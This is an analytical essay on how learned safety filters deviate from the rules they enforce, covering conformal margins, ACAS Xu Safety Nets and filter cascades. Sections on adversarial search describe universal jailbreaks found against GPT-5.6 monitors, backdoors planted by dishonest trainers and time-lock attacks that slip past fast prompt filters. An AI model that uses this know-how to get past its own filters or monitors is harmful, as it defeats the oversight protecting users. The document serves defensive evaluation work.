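Here a is the long-run error rate the user will accept, g sets the speed of adjustment, and e_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 if it did not. With a at 20 percent and g at 0.05, an excessive error lowers a_t by 0.04, which widens the margin. Any other step raises a_t by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five has an excessive error. If excessive errors continue, the margin becomes infinite and the safer policy takes over completely.

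Successive states of a moving machine are not exchangeable, so the ordinary conformal guarantee does not apply to them. The adaptive version does not need exchangeability. After T steps, the share of excessive errors differs from a by at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + g) / (T × g),

where a₁ is the starting value. If a₁ is also 20 percent, the difference is at most 2.8 percentage points after 600 steps.

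Huriot and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that steers around two obstacles. The filter had learned from a car with constant speed and exact steering, and the tests added random disturbances to both. The table gives the average number of steps per run, out of about 600, on which the learned safety value fell below the required level.

| Conditions | Fixed threshold | Adaptive margin |
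|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random speed | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random steering | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 |

In a harder simulation, where a car used camera images to reach a series of goals, a fixed threshold led to 140 unsafe steps in 1,000. An adaptive margin at the 20 percent setting led to 36, and the car reached about as many goals, 1.20 per run against 1.16. Without a filter, it reached 5.92 goals but spent 287 steps in states that the filter classified as unsafe. Using any filter therefore caused most of the loss in performance, and the adaptive margin added little.

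The guarantee is based on comparing the filter's predictions with its own later assessments, and the counts of unsafe steps rely on those assessments too. If the filter consistently rates a dangerous state as safe, its predictions will match its assessments and the margin will stay narrow, but the car may still crash. The method also limits how often errors occur but not when, so they could all occur in the few seconds when an obstacle is near. A text filter could use the same update only if reference verdicts arrived steadily during use. If one message in a thousand were audited, 600 updates would take 600,000 messages.

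## When someone searches for the filter's errors

A disagreement rate weights each error by how often ordinary users run into it. Someone trying to get past the filter can search for errors and needs only one, so the filter's security depends on how hard an error is to find. If the filter and the rule disagree on one ordinary input in a million, the disagreement rate is negligible, but a person who knows such an input can use it on every attempt.

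In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) used handwritten letters to imitate someone who searches for a filter's errors. They trained a classifier, picked out letters it got wrong, and repeated them many times in the test set, as a spammer would keep sending an image that gets through. The classifier had not changed, but its error rate depended largely on how many copies they added.

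Knowing how the filter works can greatly shorten the search. Random simulations of the ACAS Xu networks rarely produced near-collisions, but Bak and Tran's backward search, which used the networks themselves, found some in less than a minute. People who attack a chatbot usually can't see inside its filter, but they can learn from each refusal.

### What the average still shows

Someone who sends violations at random gets each one past the filter with probability q, the miss rate, so the first success takes 1/q attempts on average. An attacker need not average more attempts than this, because random search is always available, and a better method may take far fewer.

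The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on the share of violations the filter misses, which can be much higher than its overall disagreement rate. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is a violation, and the filter disagrees with its policy on one exchange in a million, always by missing a violation. The filter then misses a tenth of all violations, so someone trying violations at random would need about ten attempts to get one through, rather than a million. To show with 95 percent confidence that a random search would take at least a million attempts on average, testers would need the filter to block about 3 million known violations without missing any.

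The average also measures protection against careless misuse, because people who break a policy without trying to evade the filter send messages much like those in past traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used past ChatGPT conversations to forecast violations by a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Based on the model's answers to the last turn of those conversations, it forecast that about 8.6 turns in every 100,000 would violate OpenAI's harassment policy. A filter that catches 90 percent of the violations in such traffic provides that much protection against careless misuse, even if an expert could easily defeat it.

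An expert's attack does the most damage when it works for many different requests. The attacker has to find such a universal jailbreak only once and can then reuse it. If someone took 30 hours to find one and used it for 1,000 requests before the developer closed the gap, the search would have taken less than two minutes per request.

Attackers can also undermine the error bounds that researchers compute from unlabelled inputs. Marchant and colleagues altered up to half of the new images in their tests, within tight limits, to push the true error rate as far above the bound as possible. With half the images altered, their corrected loss always gave the largest discrepancy, which makes it the safest of the three losses they tested. But they concluded from these tests that the assumptions behind the bound don't always hold.

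### Errors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can hide disagreements from anyone who tests a model only by submitting inputs. Its example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's test data, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly. This kind of hidden mechanism is called a backdoor.

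The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier gives the trainer's chosen verdict on inputs that carry a valid signature and the original verdict on all others. To find a hidden disagreement without the key, a tester would have to forge a signature. No efficient method can do that if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

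Any error rate the bank estimated from random applications would still be correct, because signed inputs are too rare in ordinary traffic to affect it much. But the company could turn any rejected application into an approved one.

Testing every possible input would expose the backdoor. This is practical when the rule is a finite table and the system rounds each input to a table entry, but not when the inputs are sentences.

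Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from a tester who has the training data and can read every weight. The trainer follows the standard procedure on unaltered data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. They proved this for simple networks with one hidden layer, under further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. The signature-based backdoor works for any classifier, but someone who inspects the network might notice the added signature check.

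These theorems concern dishonest trainers and don't show that honest training leaves errors that are equally hard to find. But they mean that a builder who gets a filter from a stranger can't make up for the lack of trust with more testing, and needs some control over how the filter was made. Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged.

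### Filters weaker than the model they guard

An honestly trained filter can still fail because it has too little computing power. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can block every harmful prompt and still let ordinary ones through.

Ball and colleagues' proof relies on time-lock puzzles. Anyone can quickly lock a message in such a puzzle, but opening it takes a long computation that nobody can shorten. They construct a language model that opens puzzles in its prompts and follows the instructions inside. A much faster filter doesn't have time to open the puzzle and can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one, so it has to let both through or block both.

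The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide one, and that the filter lacks full access to the model's internals while in use. It shows only that such a model can exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. They respond that artificial-looking weaknesses have caused real losses, as in 2016, when an attacker used one to steal more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts.

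Two further theorems cover slower and more powerful filters, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. Another theorem shows that a model's answers can be harmful in a way that no efficient filter checking those answers can detect, even one that runs for longer than the model. This depends on the harm being hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues point out that when harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is easy to build. Their example of a harder case is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. Instructions for making a weapon are probably easier to recognise, at least for a trained reader who sees them in plain language.

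Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Their proofs support this if "safe" means guaranteed against every possible attack on every possible model. They don't show how often a particular filter fails on a particular model, or how much work an attacker would need. The first theorem doesn't cover a probe that reads the guarded model's activations, because such a probe can use the results of the model's own computation. This doesn't prove that such a probe would work.

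The theorem about fast filters also gives a reason to expect a fast filter to disagree with a slow judge on some inputs. If reaching the right verdict on an input takes more computation than the filter can do, the filter can only guess. Attackers have an incentive to look for such inputs, even if they are rare in ordinary traffic.

### Filters that may abstain

A filter that must always answer "allow" or "block" can't have a low error rate against someone who keeps submitting inputs it gets wrong. *Beyond Perturbations* shows that a guarantee is possible if the filter may decline to classify some inputs. Its algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier on labelled examples. It then receives a batch of new inputs, which an attacker may have chosen with full knowledge of the classifier.

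Rejectron looks for a second classifier that agrees with the original on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. It sets aside every input on which the two differ, then repeats the search until no such classifier remains. If an attacker has flooded the new inputs with copies of one example that the original misclassifies, the true rule is such a classifier, so the search can't end while the copies remain.

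With n labelled examples and n new inputs, the share of the batch that Rejectron gets wrong is at most

√(2V log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/η) / n,

where η is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. The same limit applies to the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly sets aside. V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of inputs that members of the family can label in every possible combination.

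The limit is discouragingly high for real filters. A linear probe that reads 4,096 activations has a VC dimension of 4,097, so with a million labelled examples and a million new inputs, the limit is about 41 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent would take about 2.6 billion of each. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some families of classifiers, no method can do much better as the numbers of examples and inputs grow.

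A limit on the share of errors protects better against large numbers of attacks than against single ones. With 2.6 billion inputs, a limit of 1 percent still allows 26 million errors, and an attacker who wants one forbidden answer needs only one error. The method also has to process the inputs as a batch, although a service could run it once a day and review the inputs it sets aside. The basic guarantee assumes that the true rule belongs to the family of classifiers and doesn't change. If even the best classifier in the family is wrong on a small share of inputs, the guarantee becomes much weaker.

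A later paper, *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026), removes the need for a batch. It considers a stream of T inputs into which an attacker can insert their own at any point. The filter learns the correct verdict after each input. It is penalized for every wrong verdict and every abstention on an ordinary input, but not for abstaining on the attacker's inputs.

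If the filter knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, its total loss can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T, the number of inputs. If it doesn't, Edelman and Goel prove that the loss must grow at least as fast as √T, even for a very simple family of rules. For a million inputs, the square root is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14, though both results leave out constant factors. Reliable knowledge of ordinary traffic is therefore useful even against attackers. But the logarithmic result assumes that the filter can get exact answers to any question about the distribution, and no real audit can supply them.

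A filter that doesn't know the distribution must also trade wrong verdicts against wrongful abstentions. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves that for any α between 0 and 1, some attacker can force either about T^α wrong verdicts or about T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions over T inputs. With a million inputs and α at 0.25, that is about 32 wrong verdicts or 32,000 wrongful abstentions, ignoring constants. A service that wants very few mistakes under attack should expect to send many harmless inputs for further review.

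### Certified robustness and changes of wording

Another approach is to prove that a filter gives the same verdict on every input within a stated distance of a given input. The filter is then called certifiably robust at that input. The usual technique, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the classifier's answers. Nearby inputs produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so their average answers can't differ by much.

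Goldwasser and colleagues proved in their work on backdoors that smoothing protects even a maliciously built classifier if the attacker's change is small compared with the noise that smoothing adds. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the verdicts less accurate. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who knows the amount of noise and can make a larger change without anyone noticing.

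A certificate also shows only that the filter's verdict stays the same within the certified distance. If the verdict of the rule it replaces changes within that distance, the filter must be wrong somewhere. This matters less for photographs, where altering each pixel very slightly almost never changes what the picture shows.

The number of characters changed in a text is a poor measure of how much its meaning has changed. "I won't hurt you" and "I will hurt you" differ by a few characters, but only the second is a threat. A French translation of the threat shares few characters with it but means the same thing. If a certificate measured distance in characters, a radius around the threat large enough to include the translation would also include the harmless sentence, so the filter would have to treat all three alike.

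Other measures of distance don't remove the difficulty. A builder can convert messages into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning and certify the filter for small changes in those numbers. But an attacker changes the words, and nobody has proved that every rewording with the same meaning produces numbers close to the original's. A certificate could instead cover a fixed list of synonyms. A 20-word message with three synonyms for each word has about a trillion versions, and a mathematical bound might cover them all at once. The certificate would still not cover translations or sentences with a different structure.

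Attackers also have no reason to keep their changes small. *Beyond Perturbations* cites a study of explicit images used for advertising and phishing. The people who made these images used conspicuous distortions to evade detectors. Certified robustness is therefore most useful where physics limits what can change, such as noise in a sensor reading. Builders of text filters can test a sample of rewordings, but this gives another average, and an attacker can still look for a rewording outside the sample.

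### High recall and quick jailbreaks

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, show how much a filter's average performance can differ from its performance when someone searches for its errors. The company tested the model's misuse monitors on difficult, expert-checked sets of borderline real traffic, cases from its investigators and synthetic examples. The monitors caught 94.8 percent of the high-risk cases in biology and 80.6 percent in cybersecurity.

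The UK government's AI Security Institute searched for ways past the same safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs between rounds. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them.

A universal jailbreak that gets one forbidden exchange past the monitors tends to get others past too, so treating the misses as independent understates the chance that a whole task gets through. Suppose a task needs ten exchanges that the policy forbids, and the monitors' recall means they miss each one with a probability of 19.4 percent. If the misses were independent, all ten would get through only about once in 13 million attempts.

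Unlike outsiders, the institute's testers could read the reasoning of the monitor that makes the final decision, knew the exact wording of the policy, and saw at once how the classifiers labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably need longer. But a popular service may have many more attackers than the institute has testers, and those attackers have months instead of hours. OpenAI describes the institute's universal jailbreaks only for cybersecurity. That fits the higher recall in biology, but it doesn't show that the biology monitors withstood an equal effort to break them.

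OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lets us compare two generations of models. The first three rows below show how the models responded without the monitors. The last two come from SecureBio, an outside organisation that tested the models with safeguards in place.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests handled safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Severe biology jailbreak attempts refused | 10.3% | 98.2% |
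| Cybersecurity jailbreak attempts refused | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| SecureBio: requests it wanted refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol handled 94.3 percent of severe biology requests safely but refused only 10.3 percent of the jailbreak attempts. OpenAI had other models write those attempts to defeat its earlier models, so the low score isn't an estimate of how often real users would succeed. GPT-6 Astra's high scores show that attacks designed for its predecessors mostly fail against it, including those from an attacking model that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training. They don't show how well Astra would resist a search for its own errors.

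SecureBio's results also show that recall depends on who writes the test. Its figure of 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol is far below the 94.8 percent that OpenAI reports for the biology monitors. The two figures don't contradict each other, because SecureBio used its own requests, decided which ones deserved a refusal, and measured the whole system's response. Neither figure measures how long the system would withstand someone who keeps trying to get past it.

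### What a repaired attack shows

OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using more than 700,000 hours of processor time. With the safeguards running, the best attack it found completed 10.0 percent of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack completed none.

OpenAI's engineers knew the attack when they made the repair, so running it again is like testing a classifier on its training examples. The 0 percent is therefore not a new estimate of the miss rate. If the test had included 300 independent tasks, the usual bound would show that this attack succeeds on at most 1 percent of similar tasks, but it would not cover attacks that the search had missed.

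A repair may fix a single error or many related ones. An engineer who corrects one wrong advisory among the 120 million grid points of ACAS Xu lowers the disagreement rate by less than a hundred-millionth. A developer who retrains the filter on many variants of an attack can fix a broader set of errors, if the filter learns what the variants have in common. The original attack succeeds 0 percent of the time after either repair, so to tell them apart, testers need attacks that the people making the repair have not seen.

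The tests of GPT-6 Astra separate these possibilities better. OpenAI first reran jailbreaks from earlier periods and found no material regressions. It then tried systematic variations on established attacks, and none produced a successful exploit on its benchmark, so its earlier repairs had evidently reached beyond the exact attacks it knew. But when it searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits. Four private companies also searched for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

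A developer who repeats this cycle many times may find that each search takes longer than the last. That would be encouraging, but Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolating from repairs also applies. A run of successful repairs doesn't show how many weaknesses remain or how hard the next one will be to find.

### Measuring the effort

If no test can show that a filter has no exploitable errors, developers can at least report how hard people searched and what they found. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the work of Sharma and colleagues, reports this for four versions of Anthropic's filters against requests for help with weapons. The researchers paid testers to find a single method for getting detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions,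 with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model.

The last column of this table adds 95 percent intervals, assuming that discoveries occur independently and at a constant rate.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 1,000 queries | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
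| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The final system has the lowest rate, about a quarter of the earliest one's, but that figure is based on a single discovery. If the two systems were equally hard to break, a gap at least this large in the final one's favor would still appear by chance about 15 percent of the time. The real uncertainty is larger because queries are not independent trials. A tester may send thousands of similar queries while developing one attack. The rewards, questions and guarded models also changed between some rounds.

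The hours testers needed to find a vulnerability are easier to interpret, but they can also mislead because they leave out the time of testers who found nothing. The one vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours. For the earliest system, testers found four methods that worked on all eight questions, which took an average of 27 hours each to find. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system in total, and nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions.

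If we again assume a constant rate, finding no such method in 1,736 hours means, with 95 percent confidence, that similar testers would find one at most about once every 580 hours. This bound is useful, but a hundred people could put in 580 hours in less than a working day. The bound also applies only to people with similar skills, tools and motivation. Testers in the paid programme also found no method that worked on all eight questions for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

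Computing time is an even less reliable measure of how thorough a search was. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports about 200,000 processor hours for one part of its automated search, compared with more than 700,000 for GPT-5.6. The newer figure is incomplete, and OpenAI says its attacking models have become more efficient, so the smaller number doesn't mean OpenAI searched less thoroughly.

The quality of the answers an attack obtains also matters. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two attacks of the kind that worked against the earliest system. The model's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one attack and to 49 percent with the other. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak for GPT-5.6, tested with blocking turned off, left the model's success rate on CyberGym almost unchanged, at 83.0 percent compared with 83.6 percent without it. OpenAI's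 jailbreak would be far more valuable to a criminal than the other two attacks, although all three would count equally in a simple tally of vulnerabilities.

OpenAI reports its tests of multi-turn jailbreaks in a more informative format. It counts the model as successful only if it resists every one of a fixed number of attempts, and shows how the success rate falls as that number grows. A service's owner can compare the number of attempts with the resources of the attackers they expect. The results still describe only the attackers in the test, so they should come with a description of who those attackers were, what they could see, and whether they could adapt after each refusal.

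## Closing the gap that remains

A system can follow its rule more closely than its learned filter does if something else handles the inputs the filter gets wrong. When a computer can list every input, the builder can find all the filter's errors in advance and store the right answers. Otherwise, the system has to pick out doubtful inputs as they arrive and send them to a slower judge.

### Storing every disagreement

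To make a Safety Net, the builder runs the network at every grid point and stores the table's answer wherever the two differ. In use, a program rounds each input to the nearest grid point and looks up that point in the store, running the network only if there is no entry. The system therefore matches the table at every grid point however bad the network is, though a worse network needs a larger store.

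In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues published Safety Nets for two simplified systems like those of Julian and Kochenderfer: HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
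| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The researchers trained and tested the networks on the complete table. The networks are never used on points outside it, so overfitting does no harm. Learning only which advisory is best, instead of every advisory's score, cut the typical number of corrections at least tenfold for small networks. Widening the layers beyond 50 to 100 neurons brought little further improvement.

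Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB or more that a table-only version of ACAS X needs. Both Safety Nets would fit on a recent flight computer, but the comparison isn't like for like. HCAS, for example, fixes each aircraft's speed at 200 feet per second, which removes two of the seven quantities in the full table.

A fairer comparison is with the tables for HCAS and VCAS themselves. A list with one byte per grid point, enough to record the best advisory, would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS. Both lists are smaller than the Safety Nets and need no network.

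The Safety Nets are larger because each correction takes so much space, about 210 bytes in HCAS and 280 in VCAS. The store has to record the grid point for each correction, whereas a plain list identifies it by the entry's position. At 280 bytes per correction, a Safety Net is smaller than a list with one byte per point only if its networks are right at more than 99.6 percent of points, even if the networks take up no space. The researchers estimate that a format with 17 bytes per correction would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB. That is smaller than the one-byte list, but a list that packs each of the nine advisories into four bits would take only 17.4 MiB.

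Compact storage may not be enough at full scale either. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion grid points per part, compared with 53,792 in each of the 40 parts of HCAS. If the networks were still correct at 99.65 percent of points, each part would need 4.2 million corrections. Even at 5 bytes per correction, 40 parts would take 840 MB, more than the 512 MB on a recent flight computer.

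### Inputs between the grid points

The guarantee covers the grid points, but aircraft are usually between them. If the reference system rounds to the nearest point, as Boniol and colleagues describe, a Safety Net that rounds in the same way always agrees with it. However, Christensen and colleagues say the original table-based versions interpolate scores between neighbouring points, which can produce a different advisory from the one at the nearest point. The builder therefore has to copy how the reference system handles inputs between grid points, as well as the table's contents.

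An earlier Safety Net covered whole regions. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) divided the space into boxes with grid points at their corners. For each box, verification software worked out which advisories the network could give anywhere inside it and checked whether the table also allowed all of them in that box. Every box where the software couldn't confirm this went into the store.

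The first verification tool took about 15 minutes. It overestimated what the network might do, so it could prove that a box was safe to leave to the network but not that a box was unsafe. Two slower tools then ran for 48 to 63 hours on the undecided boxes, most of which were in areas where the system orders a turn.

That work covered 304,000 boxes, all with the aircraft at fixed speeds and already at the same altitude. Allowing the speeds to vary would raise the number to 36.8 million, which would take the slower tools at least eight months at the same pace. Checking grid points is far quicker. The VCAS Safety Net produces an advisory in about 46 microseconds on an ordinary processor, so comparing all 36.5 million points would take about half an hour. A builder who knows that the rule rounds its inputs has little reason to run the slower check.

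### Exact compression without a network

To make the branching diagrams described earlier, Boniol and colleagues wrote each state's position on the grid as 30 binary digits. A diagram branches on one digit at a time until it reaches an answer. A full tree would be enormous, but ACAS Xu gives the same advisory across large regions, so many branches are identical. The method keeps only one copy of each, and the result is a binary decision diagram.

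The researchers first built a yes-or-no diagram for each of the five advisories and checked that exactly one of them returns "yes" in every state. They could then discard the largest diagram, because its advisory applies wherever the other four return "no".

The size of a diagram depends on how the builder numbers the grid and orders the digits. Boniol and colleagues numbered the grid so that neighbouring positions differ by a single digit, so neighbouring states with the same advisory tend to share branches. For one table, reordering the digits reduced the diagram from 902,180 branching points to 483,638.

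The five finished diagrams take 11.9 MB in total and cover about 449 million states, while the HCAS Safety Net takes 5 MB and covers 2.15 million. The diagrams therefore cover about 200 times as many states in less than two and a half times the space. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two methods compressed different tables.

The networks aren't faster either. On a desktop computer, a diagram took 0.45 microseconds on average and a network took 1.58. In an aircraft, the slowest evaluation matters more than the average. On the four embedded boards, it took 0.2 to 5.8 milliseconds for the diagram and 1.4 to 16.4 for the network. On a programmable chip, the diagram never took more than 2.2 microseconds, though it used over 70 percent of the chip's memory. ACAS Xu needs one decision a second, so all of these are fast enough.

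ACAS Xu didn't need a learned filter for a single intruder. The case for a network is stronger when several aircraft approach at once, because the system then needs the scores that the diagrams leave out. Storing those scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. The networks in the new Safety Nets don't solve this problem, because they also learned only the best advisory.

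Decision diagrams also depend on regularity in the table. If the table's answers changed erratically from one point to the next, the diagram would have few identical branches to merge. A network would probably fit such a table poorly too.

### When the rule is itself a network

Sometimes the reference rule is a neural network. For example, a company may have tested a network thoroughly and then want to run a pruned copy, with some connections removed to save computation. The inputs are continuous, so nobody can compare the two networks on every one, but verification software can sometimes prove a limit on how much their outputs differ across a whole region of inputs.

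Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, do this by merging the two networks into one that runs them side by side on the same input. If one has fewer layers, they add layers to it that copy their input. A final layer subtracts one output from the other, so any limit on the merged network's output is a limit on the difference. They used the method to speed up safety checks on the ACAS Xu networks. If the smaller network's outputs stay further from the unsafe range than the limit on the difference, the larger network must be safe too.

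The limits can be very loose if the software analyses the two halves separately. Suppose both outputs range from 0 to 10 over some region but never differ by more than 0.1 on the same input. The two ranges alone guarantee only that the difference is at most 10.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, avoid this by tracking the difference through every layer. Suppose the values entering a layer are x in the first network and y in the second. The layer multiplies them by weights W₁ and W₂ and adds constants b₁ and b₂. The difference afterwards is

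(W₁x + b₁) − (W₂y + b₂) = W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other two are what this layer adds. If the two networks' weights are nearly equal in this layer, it adds little and the limit stays tight. The method therefore suits a pruned copy of a network but helps little with a small filter trained from scratch, whose weights are unrelated to those of the network it imitates.

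Two networks with very similar outputs can still give different verdicts when two scores are nearly tied. Teuber and colleagues prove that finding an input on which two networks choose different answers is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Over a large region, a pruned network usually can't be proved to agree with the original, because pruning nearly always changes some verdicts.

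They therefore ask for less: the second network must give the same verdict wherever the first has a confidence of at least δ. At that confidence, the first network's top score leads every other score by at least

ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

At 99 percent confidence, the lead is at least 4.6. If no score differs by more than 2.2 between the two networks, the lead can shrink by at most 4.4, so the second network must choose the same answer. In tests of this weaker property, their software certified more than four times as many cases as a leading general-purpose verifier.

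Teuber and colleagues take the trusted network as the first of the two, but a filter builder would gain more by putting the filter first. The proof would then show that the rule agrees with the filter whenever the filter is confident, so the system would need to consult the rule only when the filter is unsure. Language models are far too large for this kind of proof, so the systems that protect them have to rely on a filter's confidence without one.

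### Lists that must have no misses

Part of a rule may be a list, such as the known phishing addresses that a web browser must block without exception. The usual tool is a Bloom filter, a compact record of the list that never misses a listed item but wrongly reports a small share of unlisted ones. For a false-block rate of f, it needs about 1.44 × log₂(1/f) bits per item, so a list of a million addresses takes about 1.2 MB at a rate of 1 percent.

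*The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska et al., 2018) proposed a learned version of the Bloom filter and illustrated it with a phishing blocklist. A classifier blocks any address that looks suspicious enough. The builder runs the classifier on the whole list and puts every address it misses into a small ordinary Bloom filter. This backup filter checks every address the classifier allows, so the system blocks every listed address.

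Suppose the classifier catches half the list and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of other addresses. A backup for the remaining 500,000 addresses, also with a false-block rate of 0.5 percent, takes about 0.7 MB. If c and b are the false-block rates of the classifier and the backup, the combined rate is

c + (1 − c) × b,

which is again about 1 percent. The learned version saves space if the classifier takes less than about 0.5 MB.

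Mitzenmacher (2018) pointed out that the backup's part of this rate hardly depends on which addresses people visit, because a Bloom filter scrambles each address before looking it up. The classifier's part depends on how suspicious the addresses look. If people start visiting more genuine bank login pages, and the classifier wrongly blocks 10 percent of them, the combined rate for those pages is about 10.5 percent. The guarantee of no misses holds however traffic changes, but the false-block rate needs testing on the addresses people actually visit.

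The guarantee also covers only exact matches. If a phisher changes one character of a listed address, the new address is not on the list, and only the classifier can catch it. Similarly, a chatbot's developer could store every known jailbreak and be sure of blocking exact copies, but not rewordings.

### Passing doubtful inputs to a judge

Nobody can list every possible input to a written policy, so the system has to decide during use which of the filter's verdicts to trust. In a cascade, a filter that uses little compute examines every input and passes the doubtful ones to a judge that uses more. In the simplest design, the filter can only allow or flag an input, and the judge decides whether to block the flagged ones.

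Such a system catches a violation only if both stages do, so its recall is the filter's recall multiplied by the judge's recall on the violations the filter flags. If the filter flags 98 percent of violations and the judge blocks 95 percent of those, the system's recall is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93 percent. If the judge's 95 percent was measured on all violations instead, the system's recall could be anywhere from 93 to 95 percent. It is lowest if the two stages miss entirely different violations, and highest if the judge misses everything the filter misses.

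False-block rates multiply too. If the filter flags 10 percent of harmless inputs and the judge wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of those, the system wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of all harmless inputs. The judge can correct a false flag but not a missed violation, because it reviews only the inputs that the filter flags. The builder should therefore set the filter's threshold to miss very few violations and accept as many false flags as the judge's budget permits.

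To reach an overall recall of R with a judge whose recall is r, the filter needs a recall of at least R/r. For a target of 93 percent and a judge with 95 percent recall, the filter must flag about 97.9 percent of violations. No filter can reach a target of 96 percent with that judge.

If the judge is the reference rule itself, the system makes no false blocks as measured against that rule, and its recall equals the filter's. The only remaining disagreements are violations that the filter allowed. A cascade can therefore be much more faithful than the filter inside it, which may raise thousands of false flags.

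The average cost per input is

c₁ + s × c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of the filter, c₂ the cost of the judge and s the share of inputs that reach the judge. At the prices quoted earlier, screening a million messages with the specialised decision model and sending 5 percent of them to GPT-6 Astra costs about $650, roughly a twentieth of the cost of sending them all.

### Three cascades for language models

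OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each described a cascade that protects a chatbot or its underlying model.

| | GPT-5.6 monitor | Claude classifiers | Gemini probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | Topic classifiers | Linear probe | Attention probe with ten-token windows |
| Judge | Reasoning model | Fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged with the probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Share sent to the judge | Not given | About 5.5% | About 8% |
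| Can the first stage block alone? | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI's first-stage classifiers check only whether an exchange concerns biology or cybersecurity, which is easier than applying the policy. If any of them flags the exchange, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard decides whether it violates the policy. A biology student's homework will often be flagged, which is acceptable because the reasoning model can let it through.

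For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI also uses classifiers that read the model's activations while it writes. When they detect possible harm, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check. If the check finds nothing wrong, the answer continues, so a false alarm causes only a short delay.

OpenAI's monitor checks both the prompt and the answer, but in its cybersecurity tests this caught few more high-risk cases than checking the answer alone. Checking prompts alone caught 74.9 percent, checking answers alone caught 79.8 percent, and checking both caught 80.6 percent. If the misses were independent, the two checks together would have caught about 95 percent. The actual figure is much lower, so most cases missed by one check were also missed by the other. OpenAI doesn't report the recall of each stage separately, so it is unclear whether the topic classifiers or the reasoning model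 let more violations through.

Anthropic's developers built two cascades in succession. In the first cascade, the small classifier was about a third the size of the large one and passed about 10 percent of traffic to it. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the small one costs about 0.33 and the escalated exchanges add 0.10, so the small classifier makes up about 77 percent of the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues report the same share. Sending fewer exchanges to the large classifier would have saved little, because most of the money went on screening harmless exchanges.

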